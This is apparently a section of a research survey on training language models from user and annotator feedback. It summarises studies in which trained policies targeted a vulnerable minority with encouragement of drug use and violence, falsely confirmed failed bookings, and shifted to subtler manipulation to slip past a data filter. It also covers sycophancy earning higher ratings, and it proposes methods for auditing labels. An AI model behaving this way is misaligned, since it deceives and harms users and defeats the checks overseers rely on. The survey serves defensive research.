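An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with no separate reward model. In therapy-style chats, the policy learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted to hear it. When a booking tool failed, the policy told users that the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and gave the false confirmation good ratings.

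In one version of the therapy task, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from signs of their character in the conversation, and gave them that encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of these users. The trained policy scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding general safety examples to the training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harm.

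Language models played the users, and the researchers deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment does not measure how often real users would reward such behaviour, but it shows that even a small minority who do can be enough for the policy to learn it. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually, because the policy usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

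Meta's social chatbot team also relied mainly on annotators, because data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Nie and colleagues did predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but they used these predictions only to help select training examples.

### What real users rate highly

More recently, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the judgment gap in real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read an AI's response to an invented dispute. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or not. In both experiments, people rated the endorsing responses 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again. After the live chats,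 people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers recorded intentions straight after the chat, so they do not know what people later did or whether they changed their minds about the advice.

Ratings from ordinary use follow a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average.

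The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had occurred. Users who had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often with expressed regret, gave fewer thumbs-up than average, while those who had adopted a false belief gave more. This would be expected if people can mark down only the harm they notice. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

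Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment and used best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers per prompt. Stronger selection did not change the share of harmful answers much, so the reward model neither amplified users' apparent taste for such answers nor protected users from them.

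### Judgments after the outcome is known

People can judge advice better once they know its outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer did not. They trained one policy on judgments made straight after the conversation and another on judgments made after a simulated outcome, such as learning that the television lacked the required resolution. Language models made the training judgments in both cases.

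The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when an $800 option would have been enough scored 0.8.

| Judgments used in training | Immediate rating (of 5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
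|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two policies' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one policy left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were imaginary and had a clear standard of success, but advice about a career or a marriage may take years to judge, and even then it may be unclear what would have happened otherwise.

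### Checks on the labels

A developer can estimate the judgment gap by having experts re-judge a random sample of labelled answers, with full source documents, no tight time limit and the original labels hidden. The sample should include answers from the latest policy, which may contain persuasive errors that did not exist when labelling began. If the labels agree with the experts but the reward model disagrees with the labels, another round of the same labelling should help. If the labels disagree with the experts, another round would train the reward model to reproduce the labellers' mistakes more precisely.

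Agreement between labellers is not enough to show that their labels are correct. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with actual correctness. The evaluators probably made some of the same mistakes because they relied on similar simple tests.

The sample can be fairly small if the rise in the false-positive rate is large. A developer needs expert verdicts on roughly 70 to 110 wrong answers from each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting rises like those in Wen and colleagues' study. Having the same chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 41 to 46 per cent, takes about 1,500 wrong answers from each checkpoint.

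Developers can also mix in unmarked tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues used practice items to screen evaluators before their study, and removed those who simply agreed with the model or submitted work that looked like ChatGPT's. They kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. Errors still rose later for 71 to 90 per cent of the remaining evaluators, depending on the task and reward. Developers therefore need to replace the known-answer items regularly with the current policy's wrong answers. They should also report the false-positive rate separately from accuracy, because a labeller who approves everything is 80 per cent accurate if four fifths of the items are correct.

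For open-ended tasks without known answers, outcome measures can help if developers don't use them for training or for choosing checkpoints. Suitable measures include whether a booking exists, whether a customer returns a product, or whether a user still endorses the advice a month later. Return visits are less suitable, since participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were more eager to return to the AI that flattered them. Developers should also break the results down by type of user and test on conversations like those in training, because a policy that targets a few people may behave well on a general benchmark.

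### Whether AI assistance improves the labels

AI can help labellers by finding errors, writing tests or predicting consequences. Liang and colleagues' results favour predicting consequences. Their simulator predicts what happens after a purchase without being given the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant cannot get a better judgment by making a product sound better than it is. This holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said.

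Wen and colleagues cite mixed evidence on debate, in which models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, while Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Wen and colleagues also point out that most research on AI assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

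Williams and colleagues found that using an AI to check training data can also replace one harmful behaviour with another. They had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations, which often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this, and a human reviewer might also mistake it for ordinary advice.

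A developer can test an assistant before relying on it by giving items with known answers to two randomly chosen groups of labellers, one with the assistant's help and one without. The items should include the policy's most persuasive wrong answers. They should also include correct answers, because an assistant that objects to everything would lower the false-positive rate while teaching labellers to reject good work.
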